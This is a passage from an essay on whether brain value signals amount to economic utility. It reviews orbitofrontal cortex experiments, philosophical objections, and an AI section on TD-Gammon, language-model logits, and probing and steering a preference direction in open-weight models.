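They raise the same doubt about a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, who could tell from a monkey's OFC activity which of four amounts of juice a picture promised. Two pictures stood for each amount, so the program that decoded the activity might have learned to recognize eight pictures rather than four values. This explanation becomes less likely as the number of options grows. If neurons responded arbitrarily to four options, the firing of only one in 12 would rise or fall steadily with value. The explanation also doesn't account for why the firing of Padoa-Schioppa's chosen value cells matched the rate at which each monkey traded one juice for another.

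Valuable options also attract attention and cause arousal. *Representations of Value in the Brain* notes that value-related signals appear even in the visual cortex, and suggests that value may adjust the strength of signals that do other jobs. In 2004 Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson separated value from motivation by promising monkeys a large or small reward for success and threatening them with a large or small penalty for failure. A large reward and a large penalty both make a monkey try harder, but only the reward improves its prospects. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, mostly reflected motivation, while neurons in the OFC reflected value. This makes arousal an unlikely explanation of the OFC signals in general. Attention is harder to rule out because, as Hayden and Niv observe, an animal can shift it without moving its eyes.

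A person's current goal is another possible confound, because experimenters nearly always ask people to choose what they like best. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, showed people sets of four products and asked them to pick the best in some blocks and the worst in others. Suppose someone looking for the worst product picks one she rated 1 out of 10, and the other three average 6. Her choice is rated 5 points below that average, but it fits her goal much better than the others do.

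Thirty people were asked to pick either the best or the worst product from a set. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum rose with how much better the chosen product fitted that goal than the others did. The researchers found no region where activity followed the chosen product's relative reward value, even with a lenient statistical threshold. Attractive sets also made people faster at picking the best product and slower at picking the worst.

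These results count somewhat against the view that the brain compares fixed values attached to goods, at least in the activity a scanner can measure. They count less against the modest realist claim. Someone who has agreed to point out the worst product succeeds by picking it, so a measure of how well each product fits that goal is also a measure of how good it would be to choose that product. Her brain must also have used information about how much she liked the products, or she couldn't have found the worst one.

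Activity in the same regions rose with the average value of the set in both tasks, regardless of the goal. Frömer and colleagues think this signal may reflect an automatic reaction to the products rather than a step in the decision. In a later experiment, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp with much better timing than fMRI. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* reports one pattern that peaked about 0.7 seconds after two products appeared and reflected how much people liked the pair as a whole. Another pattern, before the response, reflected how difficult the choice was.

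Neither pattern behaved like the build-up of evidence towards a decision that many researchers thought they had seen in such recordings. When people respond quickly, brain activity triggered by the display overlaps with activity tied to the response, and the combination can look like a build-up. In four earlier datasets, the apparent build-up disappeared once the researchers modelled both kinds of activity together. O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*. The finding concerns the timing of EEG signals, so it doesn't directly undermine single-neuron recordings, but it shows that a brain can respond to value during a choice without using that response to choose.

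### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map of the task

Schoenbaum and his colleagues, whose trained rats chose normally without the OFC, think value is only part of what the region represents. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) propose that it maps the structure of a task, meaning the situations, or states, an animal can be in and which states lead to which others. *Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation* compares having such a map to knowing a metro system well enough to reach the airport. The map would include the reward to expect in each state, so the activity of OFC neurons would correlate with value.

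Some of the best evidence comes from hidden states, which look identical but differ in what came before. In one experiment, rats worked through two alternating sequences of odours. At certain positions, the odour and the reward were the same in both sequences, but the rats' OFC activity still differed. Neurons that encoded only value would have responded identically. In another experiment, researchers could tell from OFC scans which of 16 task states people were in as they judged the ages of faces and houses.

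The OFC also contributes to learning before there is any reward to value. In sensory preconditioning, a rat first encounters two neutral cues together. One cue is later paired with a reward, and the rat then expects a reward after the other cue too. When experimenters silenced the OFC only during the first stage, the rats failed to make this inference later.

Choices between foods can also depend on the map. Feeding a rat one of the foods beforehand normally shifted its choices, and the shift depended on which food it preferred. Silencing the lateral OFC eliminated this relationship but did not affect the rats' established choices. Zhou and colleagues infer that animals need the OFC to work out a value from what they know about the task, but not when they have already experienced that value directly.

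This is good evidence that the OFC does more than compute value. But Zhou and colleagues also found that value was prominent in the rats' OFC activity, and they could separate it from the animal's position in the odour sequence. If a rat uses its map to work out what an unfamiliar option is worth and chooses accordingly, the modest realist claim is true of that choice. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* reports that OFC activity in human scans matched a model with both a map and values calculated from the current goal. Much of the causal evidence for the map comes from rats, and *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit* notes striking differences between OFC activity in rodents and primates.

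### A network that produces value

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, designed a simple network that would contain both a map and a value signal. Neurons in the first layer respond to the features of an item, such as the nutrients in a food. Neurons in the second combine these features in different mixtures. A neuron elsewhere in the brain then adds up the second layer's activity, weighting each neuron differently, and the total is the item's value. Value is therefore the network's output. They argue that it could not be the input, because another region would then already have worked it out.

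This design explains why researchers can decode an animal's position in a task from the OFC even after they control for value, since the first layer encodes the features that define the position. It may also explain why human scans mostly show activity rising with value when single neurons are about evenly split between rising and falling, a mismatch that Bartra and colleagues noted. Pessiglione and Daunizeau simulated many networks of 128 neurons and selected those in which total activity correlated with value about as weakly as it does in human recordings (0.05 to 0.1). Total activity in these networks rose with value even though, on average, only 52% of the neurons had positive correlations, close to the 54% in one set of monkey recordings.

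However, the simulations only show that such a network is possible, and its designers made value its output. One of its predictions also looks doubtful. So that the network could choose between options, they added connections that retain the previous option's value while it values the current one. When they removed some second-layer neurons, the network valued the same option differently depending on whether it came first or second, which produced circular preferences. They compared this with the 2011 finding that people with vmPFC damage choose inconsistently. But Yu and colleagues' later tests suggest that these people's preferences are unstable rather than systematically circular.

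Some experimental evidence supports the idea that value exists only in the combined activity of many neurons. In 2023 Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and Wolfram Schultz reported that individual neurons in the monkey OFC weighted the amount and probability of a reward very differently, but the population matched the weights implied by the animal's choices. This weakens the argument that varied responses in the OFC are evidence against value. But the researchers found the match only after combining the cells' activity themselves, as Imaizumi and colleagues did with the prospect theory neurons they recorded.

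### Testing value without relying on preference

Hayden and Niv argue that even neurons whose firing matched an animal's preferences perfectly would not be enough to show that the brain encodes value. Experimenters can make people prefer an item by repeatedly drawing their attention to it, which should not change what it is worth. This would change the firing of neurons that encode preference but not of neurons that encode value. But researchers estimate value from preferences, so they have no independent standard for telling when the two differ. Hayden and Niv call this lack of an outside frame of reference the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

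Hayden and Niv suggest two tests that would at least make the rival explanations less plausible. In one, a monkey sees two pictures together that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, and the experimenters compare the neurons' response with the response to a single picture that promises 0.2 millilitres. If the monkey has never seen the two pictures together before, it can't have learned a label or a movement for the combination, so learned labels or movements would not easily explain similar responses. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this test.

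The test doesn't require value to rise linearly with volume, since both displays signal 0.2 millilitres. But neurons that encoded only the total volume would also pass it. A more demanding test would combine different drinks. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues had already come close to this when they found that many OFC neurons responded about equally to bundles that the monkey liked equally.

The other test uses the mere exposure effect, in which people come to prefer something just because they have seen it more often. A value signal should stay the same when exposure changes the preference. As evidence from a related method, Hayden and Niv cite a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer, Salomon and Schonberg, in which activity in areas associated with value, including the OFC, changed when people's preferences shifted without any reward.

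The relativity problem makes it unclear whether this counts against value. If researchers can't measure value separately from preference, they can't know that exposure changed the preference but not the value. A realist could say that someone who has seen a snack many times has come to value it more, so a signal that stayed the same would no longer match its value. Hayden and Niv reply that if every change in choice counts as a change in value, value explains nothing beyond what recent events and choices already explain.

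In Shi and colleagues' experiment on the order of offers, the monkeys were biased towards the second juice, but the firing of offer value cells did not show this bias. Experimenters could repeat the recordings while varying exposure instead of order, to see whether exposure changes the firing of these cells or affects only the later comparison.

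## Whether a neural value signal would count as utility

Suppose researchers eventually found a signal in the human brain that puts all goods on one scale, and showed that it causes choices. The modest realist claim would then be true, but the identity claim would need a further argument, because the signal might not match the utility function that best fits the person's choices.

Suppose a woman called Nora has such a signal in her brain. When she considers a lottery that pays m dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing, the signal's strength is p² × m. A snack that she would trade for $4 but no less produces the same signal as $4, and a later circuit always picks the option with the stronger signal. An economist who sees only her choices between these lotteries finds that expected utility theory with u(m) = √m predicts all of them, because p × √m and p² × m rank the lotteries in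 the same order. But when Nora is certain to get m dollars, the signal's strength is m, while the economist's formula gives √m.

| Amount for certain | Nora's signal | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 |
| $4 | 4 | 2 |
| $9 | 9 | 3 |

The fitted utility rises in equal steps, while the signal rises by 3 and then by 5, so no positive affine transformation turns one into the other. The economist's function also fails when a lottery has two prizes. In an even chance of $1 or $4, Nora's brain gives the better prize a weight of only 0.25, which produces a signal of 1.75, so she prefers a sure $2. The economist predicts that she will choose the lottery. No other utility function would fit all her choices, because only √m (or a rescaled version of it) fits her choices between lotteries with one prize.

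The modest realist claim is true of Nora, but the identity claim is not. We can therefore use her case to check which philosophical objections to neuroeconomics count against both claims and which count only against the identity claim.

### Whether brain data can bear on economics

Gul and Pesendorfer argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in that argument. The first is that economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices. The second is that a theory's content consists only of what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of something.

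If the first two claims are right, no recording from Nora's brain could support or refute the economist's √m, because the economist made no claim about her neurons. As long as she faces only lotteries with one prize, p × √m and p² × m would not be rival theories.

Dietrich and List reply that sciences regularly gain new kinds of evidence, as physicists did when they detected the Higgs boson. They add that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists study pots, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Gul and Pesendorfer's first claim also looks doubtful even if economics is only about choices. An economic theory has implications for choices nobody has faced yet, and brain activity can be evidence about those choices. If researchers showed Nora the even chance of $1 or $4 and recorded a signal of 1.75, they would have a reason to doubt √m before she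 had chosen or rejected such a lottery.

Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the economist should offer Nora the lottery and see what she chooses. That would work in her case, but sometimes it is hard to know which further choices to offer. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. His choices fit no ranking of the apples, but they could be explained by a rule of politeness he is following or by a desire for the other guests' approval. These explanations involve different motives and might predict different behaviour when nobody is looking. An economist who treated them as one theory until the choices diverged would have no reason to check which apple he takes when he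 is alone.

Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to replace their theories with neuroscience. But they see this as an argument for a "brainless economics", which can still refer to beliefs and preferences.

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, economists don't use "utility" as a name for anything in Nora's brain, and the identity claim is false. The modest realist claim could still be true. Whether her brain contains a signal that makes her choose as she does is a question for neuroscience, and we can't settle it by defining economics.

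The economist Douglas Bernheim raised a more practical doubt in 2009. To identify the brain activity that signals worth, researchers have to compare brain activity with something they can already interpret, such as choices or reports of satisfaction. Fumagalli (2011), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, quotes him asking why anyone would use scans to predict people's answers to questions about happiness "when we can simply pose those questions directly".

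Fumagalli considers one way to meet this objection. Researchers could work out the relationship in one group and apply it to other people, or to the same people later. They would still have to start from choices or reports, and Fumagalli thinks this limits what they can learn. But an instrument can sometimes correct the judgements used to calibrate it. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with what felt hot and cold. People came to trust them over their own hands because thermometers agreed with one another, whereas the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Researchers could likewise calibrate Nora's signal on lotteries with one prize and then use it to correct the economist's prediction about the lottery with two.

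Here the signal corrects a theory about Nora's choices. It could show that she was wrong to prefer the $2 only if researchers had an independent measure of what the $2 was worth to her, and Hayden and Niv's relativity problem is that researchers have no such measure. Bernheim's doubt therefore limits how much economists can learn from scans, but both realist claims could be true even if economists never learned anything new from scans.

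### Electrons and preferences

Dietrich and List also give a positive argument for realism, which applies to preferences and beliefs in general. It has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions are committed to states that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat what our best theories are committed to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
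3. Economics is a normal science.

They conclude that we should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real, as we accept electrons. In their sense, a theory is committed to something if that thing is present in every acceptable interpretation of it. Particle physicists were committed to the Higgs boson long before they detected it, because their theory could not be true without it.

The argument supports realism about utility less strongly than realism about preferences, because expected utility theory is committed only to the features shared by all positive affine transformations of a utility function. A realist can accept this by treating the scale as a convention.

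Nora is a harder case for Dietrich and List. Before anyone offers her a lottery with two prizes, expected utility theory with √m fits all her choices and is arguably the best theory of them. On their view, we should then provisionally believe that she contains a quantity that rises with the square root of money, but she doesn't. They could fairly reply that recordings from her brain would be an independent reason to doubt the theory. In that case, success in predicting choices creates only a presumption in favour of utility, which evidence from inside the brain could overturn. Physicists have better grounds for believing in electrons, because they can detect them in many independent ways.

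Dietrich and List would want researchers to look for such a signal. They endorse the economist Peter Wakker's distinction between paramorphic and homeomorphic models. A paramorphic model describes the phenomena correctly, but its processes don't match the ones that produce the phenomena. A homeomorphic model describes both the phenomena and the processes correctly. Friedman's equations for the billiards player are paramorphic. So is √m for Nora's choices between lotteries with one prize, whereas the formula p² × m is homeomorphic. Wakker thinks decision theorists should aim for homeomorphic models, and says that prospect theory is an attempt at one.

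The argument fits the modest realist claim better than the identity claim. Dietrich and List hold that if something plays the role of a preference by motivating action, that is at least a good sign that it is a preference. Functionalists think that playing the role is all there is to being a mental state. Nora's signal moves her to act, so it is a good candidate for whatever underlies her preferences, even though the economist's utility function misdescribes it.

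### Choices, feelings and firing rates

Some of the appeal of the identity claim comes from the word "utility". *The Futile Search for True Utility* (Fumagalli, 2013) distinguishes three meanings of the word. Decision utility is a mathematical representation of preferences, which economists infer from choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant something feels. Neural utility is a value signal that researchers measure in the brain.

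Decision utility and experienced utility can diverge even in simple cases. Suppose a patient rates her pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. One treatment causes five minutes of pain at level 8. Another causes the same five minutes, followed by two more at level 4. The second treatment causes more total pain (48 against 40). But experiments by Kahneman and others, which Fumagalli reviews, found that people's memory of an episode depends heavily on the average of its most intense moment and its last, and hardly at all on its length. That average is 8 for the first treatment and 6 for the second. People also tend to choose the experience they remember as better, so the patient may well ask for the longer treatment next time.

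A neural signal that caused her choice would have to favour the longer treatment, even though that treatment involves more pain. A signal that passed the causal test would therefore measure what drives people's choices, and it could be a poor guide to how they feel. Measuring feelings instead would be a problem because, as Bernheim points out, neural activity at a given moment may reflect what a person feels now or her response to something she remembers or expects.

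Fumagalli denies that neural utility could replace decision utility, partly because a firing rate and an abstract construct are different kinds of thing, even if they turn out to be linearly related. Glimcher concedes much the same, but the comparison with a thermometer applies here too. Fumagalli also doubts that researchers can identify a single network that computes value, because different rewards tend to engage different circuits. That is a serious worry about real brains but doesn't apply to Nora.

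His more persuasive reason concerns what economists use utility for. He argues that they leave neural variables out of their models because any model has to concentrate on a few features of its subject, not because they think neurons can't be observed. An economist who wants to know how a tax will affect coffee sales needs a function that summarizes what millions of people buy, and one person's firing rates would help little. The formula p² × m would be the better one for predicting Nora's choices in particular. But adopting it would not reveal her decision utility, because her choices violate the axioms and so, strictly speaking, she has none.

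These objections count only against the identity claim. Fumagalli himself expects researchers to find increasingly accurate correlates of choice.

### One preference, many mechanisms

Guala argues in *Preferences* that preferences, like fragility, are dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Glass and dried clay are both fragile because they break when struck, though they do so for different reasons. A preference can't simply be behaviour, because what someone does also depends on what he believes. Guala's character Tony prefers one pizzeria but goes to another because he thinks the first is closed.

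Dispositions of this kind are multiply realizable, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same one. After a bout of food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times. The first time, he refuses because of a gut feeling. The second time, he feels nothing but remembers being ill and decides against it. The third time, he refuses out of habit. Guala says that Tony has one preference throughout, although a different mechanism produced each refusal.

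The mechanism need not be in a brain. Guala describes a buyer who compares three cars by comfort, speed and price, and always picks the car that wins on two of the three. The first car beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A hiring committee of three people who vote on two candidates at a time can produce the same kind of cycle, even if each member ranks the candidates consistently. The buyer's preferences are circular because he is saving mental effort, while the committee's cycle results from its voting rules. Economists also apply utility functions to households, and biologists have found that hermit crabs put up with stronger electric shocks before they abandon a good shell.

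A realist can say that utility is a neural signal in humans and something else in crabs and committees. This reply weakens the argument that if many mechanisms can produce the same preference, no preference can be identical to a neural signal. Temperature also takes different forms. In a gas, it is a matter of how fast the molecules move, but the radiation in empty space has a temperature too, and no molecules. Physicists don't conclude from this that their account of the gas was wrong.

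Tony is a harder case than the crabs because all three of his refusals come from one human brain. A value signal might well cause the first two, but a habit could produce the third without any comparison of worth. The modest realist claim would then be false of that refusal. Something similar may have happened in the well-trained rats that kept choosing normally after experimenters silenced their OFC. Multiple realizability therefore limits how many choices the modest claim covers, but it gives no reason to doubt the claim for choices that a value signal does cause.

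Dietrich and List use multiple realizability to defend mental states. They imagine a cat that walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by supposing that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If it then smells food in the living room, we can easily predict that it will go there instead. Someone who had explained the first walk by tracing signals from the cat's nose to its leg muscles would have to start again. Dietrich and List conclude that beliefs and desires explain behaviour at a higher level than neurons do, and that neuroscience will not replace them.

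Guala agrees about the levels but objects to calling every preference mental, since no single science of the mind covers people, crabs, robots and committees. The disagreement is partly about words, because both sides treat preferences as real causes of behaviour and deny that a theory of preferences is a theory of neurons.

Their shared view explains how Nora differs from a man who makes all the same choices by looking up each pair of lotteries in a memorized table. An economist predicting what they will buy can treat them alike and say that they have the same preferences. A neurologist can't, because damage to the area that produces Nora's signal would change her choices but might not change his. The modest realist claim is true only of Nora, although the two can't be told apart by their everyday choices.

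### Choosing without an overall value

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) accepts that people have desires and that these cause their choices, but doubts that the preferences and utilities in decision theory describe those desires. Her example is someone who usually drinks coffee in the morning but has tea before an important meeting, because coffee makes her nervous. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices look inconsistent. To find a consistent ranking, the theorist has to describe the options in much more detail, such as "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I'm not late and there is enough left for my flatmate".

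The coffee drinker may never have had an attitude to the fully described option. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep, thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. Before a meeting, something stops her and she thinks again. Her choices can be perfectly consistent and rational without any mental state that corresponds to the utility of that option.

Thoma doesn't deny that the agent's brain must weigh all these considerations unconsciously. But she argues that we can explain the choice just as well by saying that the weighing leads directly to it, without adding an overall evaluation in between.

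We can answer an argument of this kind with brain recordings, because they can provide evidence for the extra state. Offer value cells, for example, respond to the amount of a juice even when the monkey rejects it. If Nora's signal reflects everything that matters to her about an option, she has the kind of state that Thoma thinks we can do without.

In a real brain, however, the signal might reflect only part of what matters. The coffee drinker's neurons could track how much she likes the taste, while a separate process, triggered by the thought of the meeting, stops her from choosing coffee. The signal would then be stronger for coffee even on the day she drinks tea. It would help cause her choices on most mornings, but it would measure only the value of the taste, not of the whole option. Perkins and Rich's finding that OFC neurons encode the attribute a monkey is attending to makes this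 realistic. Thoma's objection can therefore apply to the modest realist claim, unlike most of the others. To answer it, experimenters would have to vary the circumstances of a choice as well as the goods, and check that the signal changes whenever the choice does.

Another of Thoma's points also applies to neural explanations. If a child says she swapped one trading card for another because she preferred it, we learn almost nothing about why she swapped. We want to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or would help her in a game. We would learn just as little from being told that her neurons fired faster for the new card, even if the firing caused the swap.

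Some neuroscientists have argued that the brain must have an overall scale of value. In a passage quoted by Fumagalli, Read Montague and Gregory Berns wrote in 2002 that without an internal currency a creature "would be unable to assess the relative value of different events". An animal can't eat and drink at once, so it has to compare food with water, and they thought it could do this only by converting both to a common scale. Anthony Landreth and John Bickle discussed the idea in 2008 as a hypothesis about how the brain compares rewards that otherwise have nothing in common. The philosopher David Spurrett is more critical of the claim that choice requires a common currency, and points out that researchers have proposed very different quantities as that currency, including pleasure, biological fitness, reward and utility.

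The argument fails because an animal can choose without a common scale. Guala's car buyer does, although his choices run in a circle. Even consistent choices don't require a common scale. Another buyer might always take the more comfortable car and look at the price only when two cars are equally comfortable. Her choices never run in a circle, but if comfort and price can both vary continuously, no utility function describes them. Each level of comfort would need its own stretch of the number line to fit all the different prices, and the line doesn't have enough separate stretches for every level.

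A weaker argument for a common currency is more plausible. Storing a separate preference for every pair among 100 goods would take 4,950 preferences, while storing a value for each good would take 100 values. A strict order of priorities is even simpler, but it doesn't allow trade-offs. The second car buyer would refuse to give up the slightest comfort for any saving, whereas monkeys readily give up a juice they like for enough of another. A common currency would be an efficient way to make such trades. That is a reason to look for one in the brain, but experiments are still needed to show whether it exists.

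### Describing choices and judging them

Economists and philosophers also use utility to work out how people ought to choose. Okasha argues that the realist reading is better for describing choices, but that the constructivist reading is indispensable for prescribing them. Nora shows how the two readings can lead to different advice.

When offered $1.50 for certain or a 50% chance of $4, she takes the $1.50 because its signal is 1.5 and the gamble's is 1. A constructivist sees nothing wrong with this choice on its own, since the sure sum has the higher expected utility under many utility functions, including √m. A constructivist could object only that her choices as a whole violate the axioms, and she could fix that by changing her preference between these two options or between others.

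A realist who identifies Nora's utility with her signal for sure amounts has to go further and say that she should take the gamble, if people should maximize expected utility. A sure $4 produces a signal of 4, so a 50% chance of it has an expected utility of 2, which is more than 1.5. On this view, Nora should ignore risk in every choice about money, simply because her signal for sure amounts rises in a straight line with dollars. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support this advice, because it leaves open whether anyone should maximize the average of a quantity found in her brain. Fumagalli, paraphrasing the philosopher Donald Davidson, writes that the consistency requirements behind decision utility "have no echo" in neurophysiology. Nora's choices can be irrational, but irrationality isn't a property that the firing of neurons can have.

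The realist could reply that the signal measures how good each outcome is for Nora, and that it makes sense to care about how well things go on average. But this is a claim about her welfare, and the patient who prefers the longer treatment shows that what drives people's choices may not be what is best for them. In *(F)utility Exposed* (2019), Fumagalli argues that even accurate and reliable neural measures of utility could not directly inform judgements about welfare or policy. Such measures might still provide indirect evidence, for instance about patients who can't speak, but someone would first have to establish how the signal relates to a good life.

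Neural signals alone wouldn't let researchers compare utilities between people, even though a spike per second is the same unit in everyone. Fumagalli describes a similar difficulty with reports of pleasure. If Adam says that he really liked the apple and Eve says only that she liked it, Adam may just use stronger words. Likewise, if Adam's neurons fire at 60 spikes per second for the apple and Eve's at 50, he may just have faster neurons, or hers may have adapted to better fruit. To conclude that the apple is worth more to Adam, researchers would have to know that equal firing means equal worth in both brains, and Adam's and Eve's choices can't establish that.

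## Value signals inside AI systems

Engineers have built machines that resemble the imaginary Nora. Some AI systems calculate a number for each option and choose the option with the highest number. Anyone with a copy of the program can read or change these numbers. Other systems were not designed to calculate such numbers, and researchers search them for value signals much as neuroscientists search the brain.

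### Value estimates that designers build in

Gerald Tesauro developed the backgammon program TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. The program chooses moves by their estimated value. Its estimates come from a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, which predicts how well the game will go from a given position. After each roll of the dice, the simplest version of the program lists its legal moves, runs the network on the position each one leads to, and plays the move with the best estimate. If someone altered the network so that it overrated a position, the program would start choosing moves that led there. The modest realist claim is therefore true of TD-Gammon. The program's estimates also come close to expected utilities, because they average the result of the game over future rolls.

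Many other systems use a value estimate only during training. In actor–critic training, which Hayden and Niv used to illustrate policy learning, the policy that produces the behaviour learns from the difference between the reward it earns and the critic's estimate. Developers have trained many chatbots this way. When training ends, they normally drop the critic and release only the policy, which gives the same answers without it.

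Other training methods need no critic. In a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the first and last answers more likely. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

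A critic's estimate is a real value quantity with known units and a known location. It helps shape the policy during training, but it causes none of the released system's choices. Someone who recorded from both the policy and the critic during training would find an excellent value signal and could easily mistake it for the source of the choices. The OFC neurons that Miller, Botvinick and Brody recorded in rats may have a similar role, since silencing them affected learning more than choice. But a brain keeps learning, so its critic would continue to influence later choices.

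A policy might still contain values that nobody designed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, point to an idealized case in which a policy's probabilities depend directly on values:

log(probability of an action) = (value of the action − value of the situation) / τ

Here τ, called the temperature, sets how random the policy is. If τ is 1 and two actions are worth 5 and 4, the policy takes the better one 73% of the time. If they are worth 105 and 104, the probability is still 73%, because the value of the situation has also risen by 100. The policy therefore needs to reflect how much better one action is than another, but not how good the situation is overall.

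Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation, not proof. They also looked for values inside real language models by training a small network to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer were enough to make this prediction. Setting the most predictive 1% to zero in a single layer reduced the model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing a random 1% barely changed it. They tested the model's recall of facts in one layer, where zeroing the most predictive 1% had little effect.

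These results are weaker evidence of value than they look. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the activations they removed may simply be unusually large, and removing those could disrupt reasoning whether or not they encode value. Also, the quantity they predicted is the chance of answering correctly, not how much one option is worth compared with another.

### The score just before the choice

Every language model does have one quantity that produces its choices. The model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities:

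probability of token i = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (e^(u₁/τ) + e^(u₂/τ) + … + e^(uₙ/τ))

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this rule is a random utility model, like the one Webb and colleagues fitted to brain scans but with a different noise distribution. Economists usually have to estimate the utilities in such a model from choices, but in a language model with public weights, they can read the logits before it chooses anything.

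Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and they nearly always favored an investment with a higher return and less risk. But an investment's logit could change when it moved from option A to option B, or when a third investment was added that was worse than both of the others. If the gap between two logits shrinks from 1 to 0.5 when a third option appears, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring option over the other falls from 73% to 62%. Normalized signals in the monkey brain share this weakness, since they also depend on the other options available.

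Logits pass the causal test so easily that passing it offers little support for realism. At a given temperature, the differences between them are the model's choice probabilities on another scale, so a constructivist can accept them without accepting that anything in the model represents worth. They also belong to the tokens "A" and "B" rather than to the investments. In Glimcher's model of the brain, their nearest equivalent would be activity in the superior colliculus just before the eyes move. A realist needs a signal from earlier in the computation, while the model is still processing the options.

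### A direction that predicts preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for a value signal in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two models with public weights from Google and Alibaba. The experimenters showed a model two tasks and had it choose which to complete. The tasks were drawn from a set of 6,000 that included maths problems, requests for stories and requests for help with crimes. The experimenters then gave each task the utility that best explained the choices, using a method from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025).

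Next they showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the token that ends the user's message. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and in every layer of Gemma the token has 5,376 activations. The experimenters fitted a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of these:

predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers fitted to 4,000 of the tasks. Together, the w's define a direction in the space of possible activations. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector.

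The probe's predictions for tasks that the experimenters had not used to fit it correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the fitting, the correlations for tasks on that topic were 0.83 and 0.87. The measures differ, but this is a much closer match than in the experiments with people looking at single items, where brain scans predicted 56% to 61% of later choices. As in those experiments, there was nothing to choose between during the recording, so the activations could not simply have been a record of the decision.

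The probe might instead have detected what a task was about. If a model usually picks stories over crimes, a probe that detects stories and crimes will predict its choices without measuring how favourably the model represents either. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that converts text into numbers describing its content. The probes fitted to the models' activations predicted the utilities better, especially for topics left out of the fitting.

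A more direct check keeps the task the same and changes the preference, as experimenters did with monkeys that had drunk their fill of one reward. After the instruction "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose, and so did the model's tendency to choose them. Across many such instructions, changes in score correlated with changes in choices at about 0.95 for the tasks concerned. In another test, researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character found talks about AI either fascinating or painfully dull. The probe picked out the matching task from 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

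The experimenters also changed the model's persona, the character it plays. The default is a helpful assistant, but one prompt described Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in suffering. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and gave each request a prewritten response that complied. At the end of these responses, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the default persona, but 1.15 points higher under the Kross persona. The text encoder's probe scored them 3.23 points lower under the default persona and still 1.01 points lower under the Kross persona.

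The reversal suggests that Gemma's probe tracks more than the content of the text. But it occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's message, and at both places in Qwen, the gap shrank without reversing. The text encoder's scores did reverse in a different test, where a prompt told the model to lie, so the encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline.

### Whether the quantity read out is the one that acts

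To test whether the preference vector causally affects Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in a prompt, added the vector to the model's activations at one task's tokens, and subtracted it at the other's. This method is called steering. The largest change they report was 6% of the average size of the activations in that layer. At that strength, Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when they added the vector at its tokens and about 1% of the time when they subtracted it. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

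This passes the causal test more cleanly than any of the brain experiments. Ballesta and colleagues excited cells with a current and could only infer which of them had changed the monkeys' choices. In a language model, experimenters can change any combination of activations at one option's tokens and leave everything else as it was. When Gilg and colleagues steered just one of the two tasks, the effect was about half as large. If both tasks were harmless, lowering the value signal for one worked much better than raising it, perhaps because the model already strongly favoured most harmless tasks.

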